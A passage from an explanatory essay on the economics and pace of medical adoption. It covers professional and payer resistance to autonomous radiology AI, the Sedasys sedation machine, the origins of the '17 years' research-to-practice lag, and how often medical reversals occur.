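| 2 | 98% | 84% | −0.18 | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | over 99% | 98% | −0.24 | 55% | 39% |

The last two columns add political influence over coverage. A payer, such as Medicare or a private insurer, decides in what share of cases to cover care with AI instead of care without it. The payer values patients' interests, but providers can sway it through lobbying or seats on advisory bodies. In the illustration, it will give up a dollar of patient value for 75 cents of provider gain. As long as AI mainly assists, providers push the payer to use it in more cases than patients would choose. Fooken and colleagues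 give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in accuracy.

When q exceeds 0.69, providers oppose AI and the payer adopts too little of it. At q = 2, switching one more case to AI would be worth nearly a quarter of a report's fee to patients, but the payer doesn't switch it. The shortfall grows as the AI improves because, above q = 0.69, each improvement costs providers more in lost fees than it saves them in time.

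The payer may also decide how many AI-read cases still need a professional's report. It can then soften providers' opposition by requiring more reports than patients would pay for, and the extra reports would look like a safety measure to an outsider. With the illustration's numbers, the excess is one report for every six AI-read cases. At q = 2, patients would do best if a professional reported on 16% of these cases, but the payer requires 33%, which raises adoption from 40% to 43%. Patients lose more from this bargain than they would if an independent body set the review requirement, although the ranking can reverse if the professionals keep none of the savings from AI.

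All of this is theory with invented parameters, and Fooken and colleagues say they do not attribute motives to particular decisions. They also assume that everyone knows exactly how capable the AI is, so opposition in their model can't protect patients from hidden faults. The model therefore shows how a profession could come to oppose a tool that works, but not how often that happens.

The results depend heavily on who gets paid, and the same profession could demand too much checking of AI under one payment system and too little under another. If a hospital keeps the savings and its radiologists only lose fees, the radiologists turn against AI at about q = 0.07, when AI can write 18% of reports. If providers instead receive a fixed payment per case, reviews take time but earn no fee, so the providers' influence pushes the review requirement below what patients need.

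This suggests a testable prediction that, for AI of the same quality, opposition to autonomous use should be stronger where doctors are paid per report than where they are salaried. In Danish public hospitals, where doctors are salaried, researchers have used past images to study how far AI could report normal chest X-rays alone. But Fooken and colleagues do not present this as a comparison between payment systems, and one example from a salaried system can't provide one.

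The paper gives other explanations for resistance to autonomous AI. The AI's performance may be uncertain or vary from site to site, radiologists may find it hard to combine their own judgement with a program's, and the law may favour doctors who stick to standard care. None of these explains why review requirements would depend on how providers are paid. Where performance is uncertain, some reviews that look excessive may be worth having, and the paper's economic model counts those reviews as part of what patients would choose.

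### Objections to flawed software

Researchers who study office and hospital software have considered whether people who resist a system have noticed something wrong with it. The abstract of *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, a 1983 article on management information systems, lists three explanations for resistance: something in the people themselves, poor design, or a clash between the system's features and the organisation around it. Resistance would be straightforward evidence of a defect only if poor design caused it. The article grew out of a working paper by Markus (1980), *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, which illustrates a political explanation with two corporate systems, one for finance and one for production planning, and raises objections to blaming technical problems.

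Lapointe and Rivard (2005), in *A multilevel model of resistance to information technology implementation*, divide resistance into five components: the behaviour, its object, the people resisting, the threat they see, and the initial conditions. The object can change. For example, doctors may start by resisting a program's faults and end up resisting the people who installed it.

The two researchers followed three hospitals that put patient records and doctors' orders on computers. Most staff were neutral or enthusiastic at first. At a university hospital, doctors came to see the new pharmacy module as slow and a threat to patients' safety, and the residents wrote to management demanding its withdrawal. Management withdrew the module for improvement and relaxed the timetable. Four years after the project began, everyone was using the system.

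A community hospital bought the same product. Its doctors complained that the system took up to two hours of their day. Then nurses began refusing to act on spoken orders that the doctors hadn't entered, and the dispute shifted to the doctors' standing with the nurses. The board barred six doctors from admitting patients. Others resigned, the emergency department could no longer function, and the provincial health ministry dismissed the chief executive. The hospital kept about a quarter of the system's functions. At the third hospital, which had a different product, surgeons who disliked entering orders forced the hospital to withdraw it from their units in less than a year.

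The same product succeeded in one hospital and largely failed in another, mainly because managers answered the complaints differently. At the university hospital, resistance led to a repair, which is better than a gatekeeper simply accepting or rejecting the software. The doctors at the community hospital may have begun with equally good complaints, but by the end their resistance was weak evidence about the software. These findings come from interviews, documents and observation, and nobody measured whether the pharmacy module had endangered patients.

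Rivalry between professions can also hinder adoption. Ferlie and colleagues argued in 2005 that boundaries between professional groups stop innovations from spreading even when the evidence for them is good.

### Anaesthesiologists and the Sedasys machine

Sedasys, a machine made by Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies. It tracked their oxygen, breathing, heart rate and responsiveness, and cut off the drug if they stopped breathing or their oxygen fell too low. The American label for propofol restricted its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys would have let other teams give the drug, with a nurse watching the patient.

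Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anaesthesia machine threatened a well-paid specialty. Anaesthesiologists earned a median of $277,000 a year and lobbied against the machine, according to New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015), which retold a Washington Post story. But the American Society of Anesthesiologists' stated objections were about safety. It cited a lack of safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

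The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) outside advisers disagreed with the society about approval, voting 8–2 in favor, with conditions, in May 2009. But the agency refused approval the next year, and the company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. Europe and Canada approved the machine in May 2010.

Both sides could cite the main trial. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) covers about 350 colonoscopy patients on Sedasys and a similar number who had the usual sedatives. Patients on Sedasys lost significantly less oxygen, on a measure that combined how often, how long and how far their levels fell. But their sedation was more often deeper than intended. Some advisers had criticised the trial for having few sites and an uneven control group. Because the trial compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives, it couldn't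 show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthesiologist giving propofol.

Unintended deep sedation was close to what the anaesthesiologists had warned about, and the FDA independently treated it as a serious problem. The anaesthesiologists had an obvious financial interest, but they were right that the hazard existed. The FDA eventually approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for places where someone with anaesthesia training was immediately available. It also required special training for users and asked for two further studies, partly to find out whether it could lift that restriction.

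The restriction was a reasonable answer to the trial. It also removed much of the reason to buy the machine, since a clinic that must keep an anaesthesia provider on hand saves less by automating the work. Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and gave it up in March 2016. *Case study*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), attributes the failure to a lack of demand, and lists both the society's opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* also mentions poor sales and a restructuring of the company's device business. Only a handful of facilities were using the machine, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, and a company spokesperson said Ethicon wanted to concentrate on other devices.

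The withdrawal left open the main safety question, whether the new training could substitute for having an anaesthesia provider in the building. Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, meant to examine how staff reacted to the machine's alarms, ended early with 51 patients. The FDA's review worked as a filter, because it responded to a fault that the trial had found. The weak market afterwards looks more like friction. It kept patients from the machine's risks, but also from whatever benefit they would have had from fewer drops in oxygen, and it produced almost no new evidence about either.

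### Radiologists and AI that reads alone

In February 2020, the FDA held a workshop at which developers discussed ways to get autonomous AI programs authorised. That June, Howard Fleishon, chair of the American College of Radiology (ACR), and Bruce Haffty, his counterpart at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), wrote to the agency that safe autonomous reading was "a long way off" (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*).

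The two societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI until hospitals were using supervised AI more widely, so that the agency could learn from that experience how to judge AI without supervision. They also wanted developers to test programs on varied data from several sites, to state which scanners a program had been validated on, and to face continued checks after approval. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that they also objected to programs that only pick out normal scans, and that they cited considerable research in which algorithms often did poorly across mixed patient populations.

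This closely fits Fooken and colleagues' model. The societies favoured AI that helps radiologists with reports they still bill for, and opposed AI that would replace those reports. But their position fits a worry about reliability equally well, since a missed cancer is more dangerous if nobody else looks at the scan. The letter alone isn't enough to distinguish the two motives.

Their response to proposals about assistive AI is more useful evidence, because such AI threatens few fees. In January 2021 the outgoing US health secretary proposed permanently exempting several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review, in which a maker shows the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Both societies and a third opposed the plan (ACR, *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software*, 2021), and the new administration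 dropped it (AuntMinnie, *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*). Most of the AI covered by the plan helps radiologists to find, diagnose or prioritise disease, so if fees were all that mattered, they should have welcomed cheaper and faster access to it.

The developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that already had one cleared product skip the review for similar ones. RSNA (2026) opposed the petition, arguing that success with mammograms doesn't carry over to lung nodules and that many practices find AI performs worse than expected on their own patients. ACR (2026) was less firm and set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition.

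The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026, and its reasons support the societies. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency looked at every product it had cleared in one category over several years. It had put every application on hold at some point, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. The review regularly found problems, then, even though many of the companies already had an authorised product. This doesn't prove that the programs were unreliable, because the agency eventually cleared them all.

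The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a program got worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. If so, radiologists' bad experiences with a program are a weaker guide to its reliability than they seem, because radiologists can tell that a program is irritating long before they can tell how many cancers it misses.

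ACR's letter shows that a profession can have mixed reasons for a sound position. Its members worried about patients' safety, but also that hospitals and practices would have to validate and monitor the software without payment, that billing codes would become harder to obtain, and that liability might change. ACR recommended that manufacturers sell exempted products only to sites that join an independent national registry, and gave its own as an example. It also suggested that the FDA might no longer need studies showing that the software improved doctors' reading if only qualified doctors used it.

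In September 2026 the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Mitchell Katz wanted a similar arrangement for New York's public hospitals. If European screening programmes publish data on the cancers that the software misses, those data will be a much better basis for judging the 2020 warning than the societies' motives are.

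### The pull of customary care

Fear of a lawsuit can lead a doctor to reject good advice as easily as bad. In a malpractice case, a court generally compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, which depends heavily on what competent colleagues usually do. If a program recommends an unusual dose, a doctor who gives the usual dose has a defence if the patient comes to harm, even if the program was right, while a doctor who follows the program and turns out to be wrong has to justify departing from normal practice. The usual dose is legally safer whether or not the program is right, so a doctor thinking only about lawsuits has no reason to find out how good the program is. Fooken and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen for the general point that the law tends to favour standard care over an AI recommendation.

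A program's departure from usual care is some evidence of an error, because usual care has been through years of use. But the legal pressure against following a program is strongest where it disagrees with usual care, which is also where a very good program has the most to add. When the program and the doctor agree, following the program's advice adds little legal risk and doesn't change the patient's treatment.

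Liability could also push doctors to accept a program's advice, again without much regard to whether it is correct. If most hospitals come to use the program, a doctor who ignores it may be the one departing from normal practice.

### What happened when supervision ended

Physicians were gatekeepers for other professionals' work long before they were for AI. Some American rules have required a doctor to supervise nurse anaesthetists and have restricted what nurse practitioners, who diagnose and treat patients, may do alone. Physicians say such rules protect patients, but they also have a financial interest in them. According to McMichael (2017), cited by Fooken and colleagues, political spending by physician groups influences these laws.

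If supervision protects patients, ending it should do measurable harm. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) found no evidence that deaths or complications among hospital inpatients rose after the supervision requirement for nurse anaesthetists was removed. The studies of nurse practitioners that Fooken and colleagues summarise are about price and access. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that looser restrictions lowered prices, and Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that patients received more routine care, but Smith (2022) found no evidence of a change in the number of patients seen.

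These results count against the idea that a profession's insistence on supervising others is good evidence that patients need that supervision. They don't rule out a small effect, since deaths from anaesthesia are rare and a modest increase would be hard to detect. Some hospitals may also have kept doctors in charge after the law stopped requiring it.

The comparison with AI is also limited because nurse anaesthetists have completed years of training and passed a licensing exam before any doctor supervises their work, so a second check has few errors left to catch. Much of the AI on sale has no equivalent record, and the FDA keeps finding problems in how companies test it. A doctor's review could therefore catch more errors from AI than it did from nurses, if the doctor can recognise them.

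## How long medicine takes to adopt new practice

People who want medicine to change faster often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients, and Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues apply that figure to AI in imaging. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an American report on the quality of care, put the lag at 15 to 20 years and called it "unnecessarily long". Two decades later, JAMA's *It Takes an Average of 17 Years for Evidence to Change Practice* (2023) repeated the figure in its title. A lag that long would give doctors plenty of time to find out that a practice was bad, if someone used the time to investigate it.

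### Nine practices and a straight line

The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which examined nine procedures that each had a landmark trial and a published rate of use. Balas and Boren divided each rate by the number of years since the trial. Flu vaccination, for example, had reached 55% about 29 years after its trial, a gain of 1.9 percentage points a year. The average gain across the nine procedures was 3.2 points a year. At that pace, a practice starting from zero would reach half of its intended patients in 15.6 years (50/3.2).

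The last two columns of this table apply the same arithmetic to each practice separately.

| Practice | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year of source) | Gain per year, in points | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
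| Eye exams in diabetes | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Foot care in diabetes | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |

Balas and Boren used earlier studies to estimate that a published finding takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks. That left 9.3 of the 15.6 years for practitioners to act on it. The 17-year figure also includes the time a journal needs to accept and print a study. Neta (2021), in *Advancing Cancer Control and Equity through Implementation Science*, reproduces their diagram, in which the stages last 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 6 and 9.3 years, a total of 16.7.

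Five of the nine practices had not reached 50% when Balas and Boren wrote, so their times to 50% are projections. The average also depends on the method used, since the mean of the nine times in the last column is about 20 years, not 15.6. New practices often spread slowly at first and then faster, so a straight line through an early figure, such as the one for the stool test six years after its trial, can overestimate the time to 50%.

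### Different starting and stopping points

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in health research and found few of them comparable. Some researchers measured from an ethics committee's approval, others from a patent or a first publication. Most measured to a journal article, a guideline or a drug's launch, and only Balas and Boren followed findings into practice.

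Two other sources in the review also reported 17 years, but they measured different things. One traced research on newborn care back through four generations of citations, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for bringing a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may reflect the difficulty of measuring longer lags, because citation indexes and people's memories cover a limited period. Lags also vary widely around the averages. In one British study, the papers cited in guidelines ranged from 0 to 49 years old, with a median of 8.

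Morris and colleagues also point out that the 6 years in Balas and Boren's sum is the low end of a range of 6 to 13, and say that the high end would raise the total to 23 years. But Balas and Boren got their 9.3 years by subtraction, so a longer wait for reviews would leave less time afterwards and the total would stay the same. The range does make it uncertain how long practitioners took to act on the reviews, which could have been anywhere from little more than two years to 9.3.

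Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, repeated the exercise for cancer control. They found five practices with a landmark study, a guideline and data on use over time, and measured how long each took to get from the landmark study to 50% use. The average was about 15 years. Doctors' advice to quit smoking took 13 years, HPV vaccination and combined HPV and Pap testing each took 14, bowel-cancer screening took 15 and mammography took 21. For combined testing they had no national trend and relied on studies from Minnesota and Maryland. The true lag for smoking advice may have been shorter, because half of American smokers were already getting it in 1992, the first year with data and four years before the first guideline.

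These results depend heavily on the choice of landmark study. For mammography, Khan and colleagues counted from a New York trial published in 1971, while Balas and Boren counted from a 1982 report on the same trial's longer follow-up. Counting from 1982 would cut Khan and colleagues' figure from 21 years to 10. For the stool test, Balas and Boren instead chose the earlier study, from 1986, while Khan and colleagues chose one from 1993.

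Two British estimates provide only partial independent support for a lag of about this length, because nearly half of each is assumed. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* gives 15 years from funding to health gain, and *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* gives 16. Both start with the average age of the papers that guidelines cite, which is 8 years for cancer and 9 for musculoskeletal disease. They then add an assumed 7 years or so for the time between funding and publication and the time after the guideline.

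Some treatments spread much faster. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 new treatments that German cancer guidelines adopted between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on a phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, came an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* (Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey, 2026) reports that US regulators approved multiple sclerosis drugs an average of 1.13 years after their trials were published, and that doctors were using them widely within five years of approval.

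HIV clinics changed faster still. They used to give new patients weeks or months of counselling before treatment. Studies in 2015 and 2016 showed that clinics could start treatment almost immediately with good results, and the World Health Organization recommended this in 2017. *So what?* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2018 most patients in the hardest-hit parts of Africa were starting treatment within days of diagnosis.

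### What people do during the lag

Producing the evidence for a practice involves examining it. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* puts a randomised trial at about 5.5 years from the first enrolment to publication, or 7 or more including the grant application. After publication, the amount of scrutiny varies.

| Stage | Length, where someone has measured it | Does anyone examine the practice? |
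|---|---|---|
| Running a trial | About 5.5 years, including publication | Yes |
| Journal review and printing | About 1.1 years | Referees check the report, which then waits for print |
| Indexing in databases | 0.3 years | No |
| Reviews and guidelines | 6 to 13 years in older heart-attack research, 1.7 in recent German cancer guidelines | Yes while a panel is working, no while the evidence waits for one |
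| Payment | No separate figure | Partly, since insurers weigh benefits as well as costs |
| Training, staff and equipment | No separate figure | Rarely |
| Habit | No separate figure | Only if clinicians compare results |

In Balas and Boren's account, the last three rows together cover 9.3 years, more than half of the total. That figure was found by subtraction, so it doesn't show how hospitals spent the time. Khan and colleagues attribute the slow spread of bowel-cancer screening partly to insurance coverage and a shortage of tests and of people to perform them, obstacles that would not have helped anyone learn whether screening worked.

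Gambrah-Lyles and colleagues compare the quick spread of multiple sclerosis drugs with the slow spread of programmes that prepare teenagers with the disease for adult clinics. A single neurologist can prescribe a drug, insurers generally pay for it, and infusion clinics already exist. No one person is responsible for the move to adult care, and there is little sign that clinics routinely use the billing code for it. Evidence also played some part. The drugs had large randomised trials in adults and effects that show up on scans, while the programmes had very few such trials. But doctors quickly began prescribing the drugs to children even though few trials had included children.

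Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical implementation gap*, found more sign of deliberation. They picked six publicly funded surgical trials with a clear practical message and tracked the relevant operations in English hospital records from 2001 to 2020. They showed graphs of the trends to 25 people, including surgeons and the trials' authors, and asked what had driven the changes. Practice moved in the direction of the findings in three of the six cases. The change took a decade for feeding tubes in stroke patients and began before the results were out for knee replacement.

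In the other three cases, practice did not follow the trial, and interviewees said other evidence had influenced them. They gave the same reason for the slow change in feeding tubes. For varicose veins, a further trial had superseded the earlier results, so a surgeon who had switched promptly might have had to switch again. Here at least part of the lag was time people spent weighing evidence. But the interviews took place years later, and a surgeon who had never read the trial could also have cited the later evidence.

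Even when researchers study a practice, unfavorable results take longer to publish than favorable ones. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which trials with positive results took four to five years to appear, and trials with null or negative results took six to eight. A hospital that waited five years could therefore have heard about most of the successes and few of the failures. In the terms of Gans's model, publication delays lower the chance that waiting exposes a harm, and the delays are longest for the results that would justify waiting.

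Many research results never reach medical practice. The diagram that Neta reproduces is also the source of the slogan that only 14% of original research benefits patients. This figure assumes that 18%, 46%, 35% and 50% of the remaining studies are lost at successive stages, for reasons that include negative results and inconsistent indexing. Treatments that doctors overlook because a study was poorly indexed are no more likely to be bad than other treatments.

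### Choosing a pace

In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) argue that their field should stop using the slogan. Of the 135 articles they examined from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, 77 did so for the 17-year gap and another 28 for the general point that implementation takes too long. They object that Balas and Boren does not support such a general claim, because the time depends on the specialty, the setting and the definition of use.

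They also argue that evidence that predates smartphones and most implementation research is out of date. This objection is weaker, because HPV vaccination and combined testing both spread mainly after 2000 and Khan and colleagues still found lags of 14 years. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach* that it is unknown whether the old average holds more generally, and they plan to measure part of it again.

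Thomson and colleagues' most important objection here is that nobody has established how fast implementation should be. They suggest that "strategic delay" can sometimes allow time to clarify and adapt a practice, which may improve it and help it last. They cite the rush to use ivermectin against COVID-19 as a warning against acting before the evidence is mature. Because a strategic delay has a purpose, the people who impose it can say what they are waiting for and end the delay when they have it.

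*FAST* (Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework for studying the speed of implementation and discusses different views of the best pace. Researchers can measure the time a practice spends in one stage, the time it takes to reach a milestone such as the first clinic using it, or the time until an outcome such as better health. They can then look for explanations in the innovation itself, the people adopting it and their circumstances. *Enhancing Impact* quotes the definition in *FAST*, which measures implementation from when somebody has turned the evidence into a recommendation that warrants action to when the practice is identifiably in use.

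Measurement of the delay therefore starts only after a guideline panel or similar body has decided that the practice works, so any further delay looks like pure loss unless something new is learned. Brownson and colleagues, including Proctor, accept that speed may be unwarranted when the evidence is still developing or nobody has thoroughly tested a treatment's safety.

### The practices that lag studies leave out

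Balas and Boren, and later Khan and colleagues, chose practices that researchers already considered effective. Suppose doctors hear about 100 new practices, 60 that work and 40 that don't, and wait 15 years before adopting any. During the wait, trials expose 30 of the 40 that don't work. A researcher who later samples practices from the guidelines will choose from the 60 good ones, and perhaps the 10 undetected bad ones, and report a lag of 15 years. The researcher would report the same lag if the trials had exposed no bad practices.

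Lag studies can measure the benefits that delay postpones, but not the useless treatments it keeps out. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research amount to a return of 9% a year if the lag is 17 years. The return rises to 13% with a lag of 10 years and falls to 6% with a lag of 25. These large differences are a reasonable guide to how much is lost by delaying treatments that work. But the calculation treats a shorter lag as only bringing benefits forward, and leaves out the possibility of adopting a treatment that a longer wait would have shown to be useless.

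The samples are unrepresentative in other ways. Khan and colleagues had to leave out cancer treatments because the guidelines changed too quickly for them to track uptake, so all five practices they studied concern prevention or screening. An AI program that its maker keeps revising is probably more like those treatments than like mammography. Alper and colleagues plan to use 159 articles about anaemia drugs for kidney patients, all of which they know a guideline has already used, and they acknowledge that this is not typical.

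These studies measure delay from the date of a trial, so they also leave out practices that doctors adopted before anyone had tested them. According to Morris and colleagues, doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. To find out which benefits and harms delay kept from patients, researchers would have to start with every practice available to doctors in a given year, including those that later trials discredited, and compare the doctors who adopted early with those who waited.

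## Whether delay separated good medical practices from bad ones

Nobody has fully compared early and late adopters, but there are records of how quickly hospitals took up some treatments that later trials confirmed or discredited. If medicine's slowness filters out bad treatments, the discredited ones should have spread more slowly, or less far, than the confirmed ones. If it only delays adoption, how quickly a treatment spread should be unrelated to its worth.

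### How often established practices fail a trial

Waiting has little benefit if nearly every new practice works. Three reviews have counted how often trials of practices already in use ended in a medical reversal. The first covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) summarises its results. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered the same journal, *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covered three cancer journals.

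| Review | Studies of any practice | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Reversals as a share of those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, ten years | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline included it or if they could prove that anyone used it outside a trial, so some rarely used treatments qualified. They counted a practice as reversed if the trial's investigators reported a negative result and no later systematic review contradicted it. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

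These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary treatment is useless. Researchers mostly test established treatments when somebody already doubts them, and leading journals may prefer results that overturn common practice. The counts omit treatments nobody doubts enough to test in a randomised trial, such as setting a broken leg. They also omit many doubtful practices that have never had a trial.

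The cancer review also found that doctors had been using each practice for a median of 9 years, with a range of 1 to 50, before the trial that discredited it. These are minimums, because Haslam and colleagues counted from the earliest use they could document. A hospital that adopted each practice 9 years after its first users would therefore have avoided at most half of the 64. Industry alone funded fewer than a quarter of the trials that discredited them.

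### A cheap drug and a new stent

Beta blockers, which reduce the demands on the heart, are the usual example of a good treatment that spread slowly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave 3,837 American heart-attack patients either propranolol or a placebo. After about two years, 7.2% of those on the drug had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo. By 1985, a review of all the trials had found that beta blockers might reduce deaths by about 25%.

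The drugs cost pennies a dose, yet only 47% of older American heart-attack patients received one in 1994–95, according to Skinner and Staiger's *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (2015). Some of the others had good medical reasons not to take it, but probably fewer than half. By 2000–01, the rate in the median state was 68%. Use became nearly universal only after hospitals' rates were made public, which Skinner and Staiger consider central to the change.

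Drug-eluting stents spread much faster. These are mesh tubes that hold a heart artery open, with a coating that helps to stop it from narrowing again. The FDA approved them in April 2003. In the main American trial, of about 1,050 patients, the treated artery caused further trouble within nine months in 8.6% of those with the new stent and 21% of those with the old one. Most of the difference was in repeat procedures. In 2003 and 2004, drug-eluting stents already made up 59% of the stents in the hospitals that Skinner and Staiger followed.

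Beta blockers and the new type of stent both helped patients, but beta blockers, which saved lives, took more than a decade to reach half of patients, while the new stents, which mainly spared patients a second procedure, took about a year. Hospitals that had been slowest with earlier treatments weren't slow with the stents. Among hospitals that implanted stents, the fifth that had been slowest with heart-attack treatments in the 1990s used the new type 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the fastest fifth. For beta blockers, the same two groups' rates had been 31% and 66%.

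Hospitals can adopt a technology quickly when it appeals to them. *Adoption of telemedicine* describes American hospitals ordering CT and MRI scanners faster than manufacturers could at first supply them, probably because the images were much better than earlier ones. It also cites a study of five hospital technologies from 1953 to 1974, in which hospitals adopted the attractive ones as quickly as heavy industry adopted its own innovations.

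### Heart-rhythm drugs before CAST

Bad treatments can appeal to doctors as strongly as good ones. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It enrolled patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs and gave them either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1989, less than four years after flecainide entered the US market.

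Doctors who used these drugs had little chance of noticing the harm. The heart monitor showed fewer extra beats, and when a patient died suddenly a few months after a heart attack, the heart attack was the obvious explanation. Scepticism based on bedside experience would not have helped, because that experience was favourable.

Growth in the use of another failed treatment is better documented. Doctors inject steroids near the spine for several conditions, including leg pain from a narrowed spinal canal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that use of these injections grew by 271% between 1994 and 2001, while their total cost rose from $24 million to over $175 million. A trial published in 2014 compared injections of steroid plus anaesthetic with injections of anaesthetic alone in patients with narrowed canals. It found no significant difference in pain or disability after six weeks.

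### Tight blood-sugar control, 2001 to 2009

The best case for delay comes from intensive care. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with higher levels are more likely to die. In 2001 a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep blood sugar at 80–110 mg/dL reduced hospital deaths by 34% in a trial of about 1,550 surgical patients. Critical-care organisations pushed strongly for early adoption in both surgical and medical units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In 2006 the Leuven researchers failed to repeat the result in their own medical unit.

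The NICE-SUGAR trial, published as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), compared a blood sugar target of 81–108 mg/dL with a target of 180 or less in 6,104 patients in several countries. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, against 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. The tightly controlled group had 272 episodes of severe low blood sugar, compared with 16 in the other group.

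That week, Robert Wachter, a leading American hospital physician, wrote in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009) that medicine's slowness, which he had long complained about, "did have one virtue: it allowed the literature to mature." The first trial had been unusual, with one nurse per patient and two-thirds of the patients recovering from heart or chest surgery. Wachter argued that better studies had often overturned such results by the time the slowest doctors were ready to act on them. He worried that official quality measures were now removing this protection. Dale Bratzler, who worked on such measures, replied that the only national one on blood sugar set a limit of 200 mg/dL after heart surgery, which was looser than the target for NICE-SUGAR's comparison group.

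Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, examined records from 49 intensive care units and found that none had practised tight blood sugar control in the two years before the NICE-SUGAR trial. About 33,000 of the units' patients in that period stayed longer than 48 hours, which is close to the trial's requirement of an expected stay of three days or more. If tight control were as harmful to these patients as it was to those in the trial, giving it to them would have caused roughly 860 deaths.

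It is less clear that these units held back because they doubted the Leuven result. In an earlier survey, 41% of Australian and New Zealand units said they had introduced tight control for at least some patients, but blood glucose measured in the same period averaged 8.7 mmol/L (157 mg/dL), far above the target. Some patients may have been spared tight control because their units reported using it but didn't.

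Other doctors used the delay to help test the new treatment. Nine of the 49 units took part in the NICE-SUGAR trial, which needed hospitals still willing to give half of their patients the older treatment. If every unit had followed the recommendations in 2002, recruiting that comparison group would have been much harder.

### Survival at slow hospitals

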